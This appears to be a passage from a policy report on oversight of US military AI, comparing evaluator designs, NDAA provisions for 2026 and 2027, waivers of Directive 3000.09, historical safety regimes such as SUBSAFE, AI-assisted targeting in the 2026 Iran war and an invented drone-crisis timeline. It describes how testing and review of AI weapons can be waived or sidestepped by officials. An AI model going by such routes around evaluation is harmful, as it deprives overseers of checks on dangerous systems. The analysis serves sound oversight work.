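| Board like the privacy board | Partial: president can probably fire members | Partial: no covert action | Weak: advice | Strong: president and Congress | Partial: yearly budget from Congress | Some, in counterterrorism |
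| Research centers (FAS) | Weak: Department assigns the work | Strong | Weak: advice | Weak: sponsor and NSA | Weak: Department pays | No |
| Embedded evaluators (Amodei) | Unsettled | Strong | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| CAISI (OpenAI's blueprint) | Partial: outside the Department, under the same president | Weak: no right to enter classified systems | Weak: cannot block | Partial: Commerce Department | Partial: small budget from Congress | No |
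| NSA | Weak: part of the Department | Strong | Partial: designates models, cannot block | Weak: within the Department | Weak: Department's budget | No |
| Steering committee (section 1535) | Weak: Department's leaders | Strong | Partial: makes policy, tests nothing | Partial: one report to Congress | Weak: no budget of its own | Policy only |

The FAS plan scores badly here mostly because it was written for a different purpose. A center that the Department pays is fairly independent of Anthropic or Google. But when the Department owns the model, the center needs to be independent of the Department, and it is much less so.

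Embedded evaluators could work well or badly, depending on details that are still unspecified. A statute could place evaluators from an outside board in an agency's AI program, with a right to send findings to Congress, which would make them similar to the nuclear board's resident staff. Evaluators whom the agency picked and could remove would be closer to consultants.

No design on the list lets reviewers block a deployment. A veto would be the strongest safeguard against an exceptionally dangerous model, but it could delay a wartime decision. A duty to answer within days is less likely to do so and is easier to defend under Article II.

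### Staff, secrecy and capture

The shortage of qualified people is probably the most serious practical objection. A reviewer needs to understand frontier models and hold a clearance, and laboratories pay such people very well. In the SecureWorld article, Rajeev Gupta of the insurer Cowbell doubts that any agency has the expertise and staff to evaluate models at the pace of AI development. FAS has the same worry about CAISI and expects it to struggle to produce enough evaluations within the executive order's 30-day window.

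Clearing new people also takes time. Anthropic's facility clearance took 18 months. The research centers avoid much of this delay because they already have cleared staff and secure buildings, which is the best argument for using them. FAS estimates that 15 to 30 evaluations a year would take 38 to 58 staff-years of technical work, at a continuing cost of $20 million to $50 million a year. The Department is currently allowed to buy 6,053 staff-years of this work from its centers, so the plan would use less than 1% of them. FAS calls its staffing estimate "very general and hypothetical", and the estimate covers only commercial models.

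Government-held models could multiply the reviewers' work. If the Department ran 20 fine-tuned models and updated each four times a year, testing every version would take 80 evaluations, about three to five times what the plan provides for. Reviewers would have to test a sample, and they should choose it themselves, since the agency would be tempted to offer its best models. A part-time board with a few million dollars could not run such tests and would mostly read the agency's own results.

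Reviews can be designed to limit the risk of leaks. Reviewers can work on the agency's own classified computers and leave without a copy of the model's weights. Under the FAS plan, tests run on isolated systems and the centers must fully disclose their activities to the agencies that sponsor them. This disclosure protects secrets but makes the centers somewhat less independent, because the agency can follow the review as it happens. Outside staff stationed at nuclear weapons sites have done this kind of work for decades. A detailed list of a model's failures would still be valuable to a spy, so few people should receive the full findings.

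Capture, in which reviewers come to share the interests of the agency they review, is harder to prevent. Reviewers may depend on the agency for clearances, money or their next job. FAS admits that the research centers "are not perfectly insulated". Lincoln Laboratory builds prototypes for the Department, so it could end up judging a system its own engineers worked on.

Industry money would not solve this. Gupta suggests a body like the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident. AI laboratories would supply funds and talent, and the government would supply authority. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should police itself, given how much its leaders stand to gain. Reviews of military models would have a further problem, because many of the companies paying for them would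 be selling to the agency under review.

A board with its own appropriation could hire the Department's research centers for particular tests, but those centers would still get most of their income from the Department. The Energy Department's national laboratories might be a better choice because they have a different sponsor and employ cleared scientists who work on AI. Some of these laboratories also do a lot of defense work, so the board would have to check for conflicts before each assignment.

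## Political support and opposition

Most of the proposals to bind military AI need an act of Congress, and they are most likely to pass as part of the annual defense bill. Most federal AI legislation that has passed since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has gone through that bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). The bill's recent history is therefore the best evidence of what can pass.

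### What Congress accepted for 2026

The House passed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026 by 312 to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. It had nearly three times as many AI measures as the previous year's act, according to GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026). The table shows the measures that matter most for safety and security, and the main weakness in each.

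| Measure | Type | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules for AI suppliers (section 1513) | Framework, then binding contract terms | No completion date; the Department must weigh security against delay |
| Assessment of AI models (section 1533) | Framework and assessments | No required level of performance; the team ends in 2030 |
| Isolated environments for trying out AI (section 1534) | Task force | Mainly meant to speed up adoption; ends in 2030 |
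| Committee on advanced AI (section 1535) | Policy and one report | No staff or budget of its own; ends in 2027 |
| Waivers of Directive 3000.09 (section 1061) | Notice to Congress | Notice comes up to 30 days after the waiver |
| Ban on certain foreign AI, such as DeepSeek | Prohibition | Does not limit how the Department uses other AI |

Nearly all of these are plans, frameworks or reports. Section 1513 should eventually produce binding duties, but those duties would fall on suppliers. The only flat prohibition in the table applies to foreign products, much like the ban in the act for 2019 on buying from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. None of the six forbids the Department from using AI for a particular purpose or requires it to stop using a model that fails a test.

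Basumallik and colleagues trace how Congress has gradually learned more about Directive 3000.09 through small reporting requirements. The act for 2024 required a briefing whenever the Department changed the directive, and the act for 2025 required annual reports on approved and deployed lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Section 1061 then required written notice of each waiver, with the reasons and expected duration. The Department can still waive its reviews, but members of Congress who want a stricter law will have some evidence of how often it does so.

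Negotiators also dropped two prominent AI measures from the 2026 bill. One would have overridden state AI laws. President Trump and leading Republicans supported it, but members of both parties strongly opposed it, according to the government-technology outlet MeriTalk. The Senate had passed the other, the GAIN AI Act, as part of its version of the bill. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and some other countries. Nvidia, the largest maker of such chips, opposed it. Neither measure concerned military testing, but their defeat shows that support from the president or a vote of one chamber may not be enough to keep a provision in the bill.

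The provisions that survived drew support from people who disagree on many other issues. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praised several of them. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2025) said the White House "strongly supports" the whole bill. Support was probably this broad partly because the AI sections left most of the hard decisions to the Department.

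### The bill for 2027

The House Armed Services Committee approved its defense authorization bill for fiscal year 2027 by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, 2026, according to the congressional news service Legis1. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported heated debates during the session about the war with Iran and how the Pentagon buys weapons. The committee's Democrats still described the result as "strong bipartisan work" in their *House Armed Services Committee Minority Summary for the Fiscal Year 2027*, which listed faster fielding of new capabilities and continued oversight by Congress among the bill's aims.

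The Senate committee went further on AI. Senators Coons and Reed introduced their bill on June 8, and the committee finished its markup two days later. The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted much of the Coons-Reed text into the base text, the draft that a committee starts from, so the sponsors didn't have to win a separate vote to add it. This is the best evidence so far that detailed rules on military AI can get Republican support, although the majority could still give up the text in negotiations later in the year.

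The bill then stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. On July 14 the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favor of beginning debate, ten short of the 60 votes needed. Most Democrats withheld their support because of the Iran war, according to *Democrats block NDAA with wind permitting language* (Picon, 2026). The bill they blocked included AI rules written by two senior Democrats. LegiScan records several more motions to take up the bill that month.

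On July 22 the House passed its own version 216 to 212, largely along party lines. The bill authorizes a record $1.15 trillion (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The AI sections probably did not make the vote close, since most of the committee's Democrats had accepted a bill with similar sections seven weeks earlier.

### The state of negotiations

No compromise text appears to be public as of early December 2026, so none of the AI provisions in the 2027 bill is final. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House-passed bill with the Senate committee's draft. The House Armed Services Committee's page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists only documents from the House stage.

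Congress often enacts defense authorizations late, so the delay isn't a sign that this bill will fail. It has enacted one for 65 fiscal years in a row, and since fiscal 1977 it has done so on average 45 days after the fiscal year began, according to Legis1. December 5 is 65 days into the fiscal year. The president signed last year's act 78 days in, 11 days after negotiators released the compromise on December 7. This year negotiators have until January 3, 2027, when the current Congress ends and every unfinished bill expires, including the Gillibrand bill.

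The chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees normally lead these talks. This year they are Senators Roger Wicker and Jack Reed and Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith. Reed has an interest in keeping the rules he helped write. All four received the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) on October 6. Lobbying at this stage can matter more than lobbying before a floor vote, because the negotiators work in private and Congress usually votes on their text without amending it.

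### The administration's objection

The White House opposes section 1524 of the House bill, the milder of the two chambers' sections on autonomous weapons policy, in the Office of Management and Budget's July 21 *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026). Section 1524 seems to be a later form of section 1513 in the subcommittee's draft, which would make the Department update Directive 3000.09 and cover AI that advises on the use of force.

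The administration argues that the section uses imprecise language and requires metrics for things that are hard to measure, such as the degree of "human involvement" in a decision. It also objects to similar metrics for decision-support AI. It says the section would result in "an overly bureaucratic approach that would discourage innovation" and delay capabilities that save American lives.

The complaint about metrics is partly fair, since a rule that a human must be 40% involved in a strike would be meaningless. But testers can measure some parts of human involvement. For example, they could include 20 wrong targets in an exercise and count how many the analysts reject, or time how long an operator takes to stop a system. Congress could address much of the objection by replacing a general metric for involvement with tests like these.

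The administration objected to section 1524 on practical grounds. Elsewhere in the same document it raised constitutional objections, saying for instance that a limit on reorganizing the military's regional commands infringed on the president's role as commander in chief. It also "strongly opposes" several other sections but only "opposes" this one. These differences suggest that the White House might accept a reworded section, though officials may have had no reason to use their strongest arguments yet.

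If the administration applies the same reasoning, it would find the Senate text harder to accept, because the text puts far more detail into law. Basumallik and colleagues also note that the text doesn't address the directive's waiver process, so it is unclear whether the Department could still skip a review for an urgent need. The White House does not appear to have published a position on the Senate bill.

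The administration has also objected to some provisions that ask only for reports. In its July statement, it opposed "excessive reporting requirements" for a new battleship and duplicate briefings on where American forces are stationed. It may accept an annual count of AI incidents but reject a 15-day notice before deployment, because the notice could slow a program that the White House wants quickly.

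### Companies and advocacy groups

The main AI companies support more federal regulation than the administration does, but their public proposals are mostly about commercial models. OpenAI's proposed purchasing rule for agencies and Anthropic's call for mandatory audits don't amount to support for any particular section of the defense bill. A company could favor testing by a civilian agency and still dislike a contract clause that requires it to report a theft to its largest customer within 72 hours.

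Contractors have more to lose from vague definitions, as Wiley Rein's criticism of the House's incident program suggests. Those that already comply with strict security rules might gain from section 1513, because it would raise costs for newer competitors. Industry is therefore hard to treat as a single opponent.

Advocacy groups disagree more about how far Congress should go than about whether it should act. The Center for American Progress' October paper, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, calls for robust guardrails in the 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the Department's legal obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation has praised the more modest approach of 2026 and also supports the incident repository. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, objected to limits set by a vendor. A conservative member of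 Congress could accept that argument and still vote for limits set by law.

### Polling on autonomous weapons

Opposition to autonomous weapons is widespread in polls, but it depends on what people are told. In late 2020, Ipsos polled nearly 19,000 adults online in 28 countries for Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, two groups that want a ban. Ipsos described weapons that independently select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how people felt about their use in war. Overall, 61% of respondents were opposed, as were 55% of Americans.

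In survey experiments published in 2016, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found that American adults were more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

These studies are old, and neither asked about testing standards, incident reports or cleared reviewers. People who oppose autonomous weapons may have no opinion on whether a contractor should have three or seven days to report a fault. The results still help explain how politicians talk about the subject, because supporters of safeguards benefit when voters picture a weapon with nobody in charge, while opponents benefit when voters picture China getting ahead in military AI.

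### Restrictions that come with adoption

The Coons-Reed text addresses both concerns. It requires human judgment, and its sponsors present oversight as a way to adopt AI faster and stay ahead of China. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee's text largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of the bill describes "the most perilous threat environment since the second World War". Pairing safeguards with faster adoption can win votes from Republicans who accept that description and want to arm faster, and from Democrats who will support more military AI if it comes with safeguards.

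Combining new authorities with restrictions in one bill also helps in negotiations. A bill that contains only restrictions offers the Department nothing in return, but if the Department wants the new authorities or the political backing for autonomous weapons, it has a reason to accept the reviews in the same sections.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would bar the Defense Department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorization, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The first two restrictions closely resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up. Congress has not passed the act, but the Senate committee's text deals with the same three subjects.

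| Limit in the AI Guardrails Act | What the Senate committee's text does |
|---|---|
| No killing by autonomous weapons without human authorization | Allows autonomous weapons, subject to human judgment, review and a way to intervene |
| No mass surveillance of Americans with AI | Less specific protection than in the other Democratic proposals |
| No launch or detonation of nuclear weapons by AI | Categorically bans AI from making the decision |

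The first two results fit the explanation. The committee turned a ban on certain killings into a procedure for approving the weapons, and it was vaguer about surveillance. The third result fits less well, because a flat prohibition on nuclear use survived, although in a bill that promotes AI in general.

The nuclear ban seems better explained by how little it would restrict what the armed forces plan to do. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and members of both parties had proposed a statutory ban in 2023. The committee left out the Gillibrand bill's prohibition on using AI to select nuclear targets, which might have had a larger effect. Congress seems willing to pass a restriction on its own when it limits the military little, and adding a promise of faster adoption helps when the restriction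 limits the military more.

However, this comparison covers only a few bills, and their sponsors also differ in seniority. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat and Coons is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the defense budget, while Slotkin entered the Senate in 2025. Slotkin's text might have done better if Reed had offered it. Pairing restrictions with adoption also has a drawback, because an official whom Congress has told to maximize the use of AI, and who has only a small testing office, may put off the reviews.

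The next table gives rough estimates of each proposal's chances of becoming law in the 2027 act. These are judgments based on this record, and a single trade between negotiators could change any of them.

| Provision | Where it stands | Main reason for the estimate | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for deploying new models within 30 days | House bill | Matches the Department's own policy | Good |
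| Ban on AI deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Senate committee's bill | Low cost and past bipartisan support | Good |
| AI incident program | House bill | Mostly internal reporting, but broad definitions | Fair |
| Incident repository for lethal AI | Senate committee's bill | Narrow scope and no notice of individual incidents | Fair |
| Update of autonomous weapons policy | House bill | White House opposes the current wording | Fair, if reworded |
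| Coons-Reed review rules | Senate committee's bill | Powerful sponsors, but more detail than the White House is likely to want | Uncertain |
| Gillibrand bill's approval by a senior official | Separate bill | Could delay deployment; in neither chamber's bill | Poor |
| Independent board with access to classified models | No defense bill of 2026 | Nothing for negotiators to adopt | Poor |

Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the 2027 bill might also include another attempt to preempt state AI laws. If preemption passed without a federal replacement, companies could be freed from duties under laws such as SB 53, which now apply to the commercial models the Department buys. Supporters of military safeguards might then face a bill that adds rules for the armed forces but removes some for their suppliers.

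### A Democratic Congress from January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will set the agenda from January. Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he could put his rules into the base text without asking Republicans. Coons is in line to lead the Senate's work on the defense budget and could support conditions on how the Department spends its money. Gillibrand, Kelly and Slotkin, who each wrote a military AI bill in 2026, also sit on the Armed Services Committee.

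The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, far more than Democrats will have. In December 2020 President Trump vetoed the defense bill over social media law and the names of military bases, and Congress overrode the veto by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Many Republicans voted to save a bill they had already supported. They would be less likely to do so for a bill that Democrats had filled with limits on military AI.

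The defense budget could give Democrats more leverage over AI rules than their votes on AI do. The administration wants $1.5 trillion for defense in fiscal 2027, about $350 billion more than the House bill authorizes. It hoped to get much of the difference through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending with a simple majority. After the election that route is probably closed, and the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee is talking about a $1 trillion cap, as McDougall (2026) reports in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*. If the White House needs Democratic votes for ships and missiles, it may see AI testing rules as a minor concession. But a long fight over the total could leave little time for AI.

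Committee chairs can hold hearings, demand documents and subpoena officials without the president's signature. The Department must soon report to them on several matters. Its committee on advanced AI must report by January 31, 2027, four weeks after the new Congress begins, and its framework for assessing models is due by June 1. If either is late or lacks substance, the new chairs can question the responsible officials in public.

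The election also gives Republicans a reason to finish the 2027 bill while they still control both chambers, and it lets Democrats ask for more in the current talks because they could write the next version themselves. But if Democrats let the bill expire, they would lose the Coons-Reed text that Republicans have already accepted in committee and would have to win Republican support for it again in 2027.

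## Whether the requirements would hold in a crisis

A law on military AI does not guarantee that anyone will follow it in a war. An official can lawfully waive a requirement, the Department of Defense can change the policy that contains it, people can quietly fail to comply, or the president can claim that the Constitution does not let Congress impose it. A waiver or a new policy usually leaves a document that Congress can ask to see. A constitutional claim may stay in a secret legal opinion for years, and quiet non-compliance may leave no record.

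### Where the current rules and bills are exposed

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09, lets senior officials ask the deputy secretary to waive its two senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver lasts. The separate duty to test a weapon rigorously in realistic conditions still applies during a waiver. But the senior reviews are the main point at which officials outside a program check that the tests took place, so waiving them removes much of that checking.

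Outsiders don't know how often the Department has used this power. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2023) that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or any that did had received a waiver.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA) gives the Department 30 days to tell Congress about a waiver. It also covers any successor directive, so the Department could not escape the duty by renaming the policy. But it doesn't restrict the grounds for a waiver, the number of waivers or their length. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, welcomes the transparency but also notes the missing limits. The secretary also doesn't have to tell the committees if a waiver runs longer than expected. A decision that a weapon fits one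 of the directive's exceptions requires no notice under this section because it is not a waiver.

The Department can also avoid waivers by rewriting the directive. Under the notice rule that the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* describes, it could delete the senior reviews and inform Congress a month later, and would then have no waivers to report. President Trump ordered a rewrite in June 2026. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to the Department to ask how the new version would prevent friendly fire against American troops. He also warned that a host country could respond to an accident by restricting American bases or overflights, which would give an adversary a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

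The Gillibrand bill would be a statute, so the Department could not rewrite it. In extraordinary circumstances, its emergency clause would let the secretary notify the armed services committees up to 48 hours after the first deployment of a high-consequence application, instead of 15 days before. The clause delays only the notice, so the application would still need tests and written approval. But the bill sets no minimum standard for the tests, so very short tests would probably be enough.

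Other parts of the bill are far more rigid. Section 6 of the Senate text would forbid the Department to develop, buy, field or use autonomous weapons, with exceptions mainly for defensive systems. The secretary would have to certify an excepted system to Congress 30 days before fielding it, with no exception for emergencies. The excepted systems include semi-autonomous weapons, which the bill defines to include "fire and forget" homing missiles. Read literally, the 30-day wait would therefore apply to a fairly ordinary new missile. The Department could field any other autonomous weapon only if Congress enacted a joint resolution naming the system and its missions, and that permission would expire after three years.

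An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment. The secretary could waive the prohibition for an "imminent threat" to national security but would have to report the waiver to Congress within five days, compared with the 30 days that section 1061 allows. The Senate committee's rules for 2027 do not mention the directive's waiver. If they became law, the Department would probably argue that the waiver still applied, and critics would argue that a policy cannot override a statute.

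### Four earlier rules under pressure

**Warrantless surveillance.** The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally required a court order to wiretap people in the United States for intelligence. In an emergency, the attorney general could approve surveillance and apply to the court within 24 hours, a limit Congress extended to 72 hours in December 2001. The act also allowed surveillance without an order for 15 days after a declaration of war.

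In October 2001 President Bush bypassed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) by secretly authorizing the NSA to intercept some international communications of people in the United States without court orders. The Justice Department later argued that Congress had permitted this when it authorized force against al-Qaeda, and that FISA would be unconstitutional if it prohibited the program. The public learned of the program in December 2005, and the government placed it under court orders in January 2007. A lawsuit failed because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had monitored them. People harmed by a classified AI model could easily face the same obstacle.

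In January 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld exempted the missile defense program from much of the Department's normal process for setting requirements and buying weapons. That December, President Bush ordered the Department to field interceptors against long-range missiles by 2004. The Department installed the first one in a silo in Alaska in July 2004. In the next two flight tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor failed to launch.

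The Department stayed within the law requiring operational tests before full production by describing the site as a test bed with some emergency capability and not declaring full production. A newer version of the interceptor began entering service in 2008, failed both intercept tests in 2010 and first hit a target in 2014. The Government Accountability Office put the cost of proving and repairing it at more than $1 billion. Supporters could reply that an unreliable defense against North Korea was better than none, and that Congress had called in 1999 for deployment as soon as technology allowed.

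In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The British inquiry found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile, that the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and that the battery lacked its link to the wider network. On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

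The Defense Science Board, which advises the Department of Defense, reported in 2005 that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed badly in many training exercises. Nobody had waived a test, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the system. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even very rare errors could kill friendly crews.

Directive 3000.09 now exempts weapons of this general type from senior review if an operator supervises them and they defend a base or vehicle against a fast attack. The Gillibrand bill has a similar exception but adds the certification. The bill's definition of a "materiel target" includes a military aircraft, with or without a pilot inside.

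The submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program covering the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it recover from flooding. Each of those parts needs documented proof that it meets the requirements. A program manager must get a separate technical authority to agree to any departure from a requirement, and a safety office audits the evidence. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, USS *Scorpion*, which did not have full SUBSAFE certification.

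Under pressure to keep submarines at sea, the Navy shortened *Scorpion*'s overhaul and deferred much of its SUBSAFE work, but limited how deep the boat could dive. *Scorpion* sank in May 1968 with 99 people aboard. Investigators never established the cause, so nobody knows whether the deferred work would have saved the boat. The program has had other failures. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a Washington State foundry falsified test results for submarine steel, and the Navy's checks missed it for decades.

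### Why SUBSAFE lasted

Putting a rule into law makes it harder to change, but people can still ignore or reinterpret it. A president secretly set aside FISA even though it was a statute. SUBSAFE has largely held for more than 60 years, although it is a Navy program that the Navy could have weakened at any time.

One difference is that someone outside the program can withhold approval. A SUBSAFE manager who is behind schedule cannot approve a shortcut alone. The surveillance program had a similar check in March 2004, when Justice Department lawyers refused to certify that it was legal. President Bush renewed it without their certification, but he changed parts of it after senior officials prepared to resign. The Pentagon's chief tester could criticize the missile interceptors but could not stop their deployment.

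Whether a requirement holds also depends on how clear its trigger is. A submarine either has its certificate or lacks it, but the missile testing law depended on when the Department declared full production. The Gillibrand bill's trigger is better than the missile law's because it exempts experiments only in a "controlled environment", and a war zone is hard to describe that way. The distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is less clear, and an official in a hurry could exploit that.

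SUBSAFE also protects the Navy's own crews, so the people who follow it benefit from it. FISA protected people who could not know whether the NSA was watching them. Gallego's emphasis on friendly fire therefore makes sense, because officers are more likely to defend a test that keeps an AI system from shooting their own pilots than one they see as a concession to outside critics. Rules that protect foreign civilians or Americans' privacy lack that internal support and probably need more outside enforcement.

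These are only four cases, and well-known ones, so they cannot prove a general rule. SUBSAFE has also had an easier task in some ways. Water pressure doesn't adapt as an adversary does, and engineers can measure the strength of a weld more easily than the judgment of a frontier model. The program has never operated during a large naval war.

### Evidence from the 2026 war with Iran

The United States began striking Iran on February 28, 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System helped identify top-priority targets and choose the weapons for them. One early strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

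Reports disagree about what AI contributed to targeting. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays reports that Anthropic's Claude, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not directly recommend targets. Department policy still required humans to select every target.

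The error behind the school strike seems to predate all of this software. Defense One reports that the building had once belonged to a neighboring Iranian military base, and that a fence separated the two by 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. According to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times account, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the analyst's note was missed and the military's systems did not share the information.

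Defense One infers that Maven let targeting move faster than people could check it. Former officials interviewed for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) disagreed. Lawfare published an argument that the Department's targeting practice was at fault, whether or not AI was involved. Both views can be partly right. Planners using an outdated list could have bombed the school without any AI. But 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which leaves less time to find an old note, even with many people working in parallel on targets they had partly prepared in advance.

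The war provides little evidence about whether officials suspended AI reviews. No waiver of Directive 3000.09 for the war appears to be public, and Maven probably needed none because it is not a weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* states that the Department is not publicly known to use any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. The most visible problem was therefore that the directive appears not to cover systems like Maven. The House committee's bill would address this by extending the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that extension a "big change".

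American forces used LUCAS, a low-cost attack drone, in the war, but outsiders can't tell whether it needed a senior review, passed one or received a waiver. The Washington Times (2026) reported that when senators asked how LUCAS uses AI, the general in charge of the military's autonomous warfare group said he would have to answer in a classified setting.

A wartime dispute over the War Powers Resolution shows how an official can avoid a statutory limit without calling it unconstitutional. The resolution generally requires a president to end hostilities after 60 days unless Congress authorizes them. Good Morning America reported that Secretary Hegseth considered the deadline inapplicable because of a ceasefire. Officials could treat a deadline in an AI law the same way if it is triggered by a disputed term such as "hostilities" or "deployment".

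### An invented crisis, from hour 0 to day 30

Suppose the Department has fine-tuned a frontier model to control armed drones that hunt missile launchers. The drones have completed 400 simulated engagements without attacking the wrong target. This shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 130, but the program's goal was 1 in 1,000. At hour 0, an enemy fires missiles at an American base and jams its radio links. The regional commander wants to send the drones out to choose and attack launchers without contact with an operator.

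| Time | Event | Rules now in force | Gillibrand bill, if it were law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Missiles hit the base, and its supervised defenses respond | No senior review needed for the defenses | Allowed, if the secretary has certified them |
| Hour 6 | Deputy secretary signs a waiver for the drones | Senior review lifted; testing duty remains | Waiver has no effect; the drones need a joint resolution |
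| Hour 24 | The drones deploy | No notice due yet | Unlawful unless Congress has acted |
| Hour 72 | Fighting continues | No notice due yet | Last moment for delayed notice of the deployment |
| Day 4 | A drone destroys a civilian fuel truck | No AI incident report to Congress due | Seven-day period for notifying Congress probably begins |
| Day 11 | Fighting slows | No notice due yet | Notice of the fuel truck probably due |
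| Day 21 | A ceasefire begins | No notice due yet | Committees lose control of a resolution introduced on day 1 |
| Day 30 | The drones return | Notice of the waiver due under section 1061 | Earliest fielding date for an excepted system certified at hour 0 |

Under current rules, the defense committees might learn of the waiver only after the ceasefire, even though the Department would have met every deadline. The House amendment, if its waiver applied, would move the notice up to day 5, so members could at least ask questions while the drones were still in use.

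The Gillibrand bill has the opposite problem. The Department could ask Congress for permission, and Congress can act quickly after an attack, but even the authorization to use force after September 11, 2001 took three days, which is a long time for a base under missile fire. The secretary could try to make the drones semi-autonomous by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets, but the jamming prevents that, and the 30-day certification would apply anyway.

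A president in this position would probably claim that Congress cannot forbid a commander from using an available weapon to defend troops under attack. That claim would be stronger here than against a peacetime rule on testing or purchasing. Courts would be unlikely to settle it in time. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) less than two months later. That was very fast for a court, but a ruling at that speed would still come weeks after this crisis had ended.

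The proposals for 2027 would not change the first few hours much. The Senate committee's rules would require verification before fielding, but it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still waive it. After the drone hit the fuel truck, the House incident program could require a confirmed fix before further use, but only if the responsible official decided the problem needed a Department-wide response. Because all the drones were in one program, the official could reasonably decide it didn't. The Senate's incident repository would record the error but would not stop the next flight.

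### The case for flexibility

Some people regard these exits as a strength of the rules, because legislators cannot foresee every attack and an enemy who learns of a fixed waiting period can plan around it. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and it doesn't require forces to eliminate the risk by never firing.

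Early use of unfinished equipment has sometimes worked well. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Air Force used two JSTARS radar aircraft that were still in development to track Iraqi vehicles on 49 missions. Waiting for the formal tests would have deprived commanders of useful information. Rigid rules can also weaken respect for the law, because an official who has to break one rule to save lives may take the next one less seriously.

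This argument justifies only a limited emergency exemption. People could check what the JSTARS radar showed them before anyone fired, while the drones in the example would act on their own errors without that check. In a crisis, an AI system also tends to face jamming, decoys and targets that its testers did not include, so its earlier results become less informative just as commanders want to rely on them. It makes sense to shorten the paperwork and the waiting period before giving up the test.

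### Waivers that end and tests that fit into a night

Making waivers expire would close the most obvious gap in the directive. The administration already accepts time limits on waivers elsewhere, since the June memorandum caps waivers of its contract-termination rule at one year (Small Wars Journal, 2026). For a weapon in combat, a 14-day limit would be more sensible. Basumallik and colleagues propose a milder rule that would require the Department to update Congress when a waiver outlasts its expected duration and to report regularly on any waiver without an end date.

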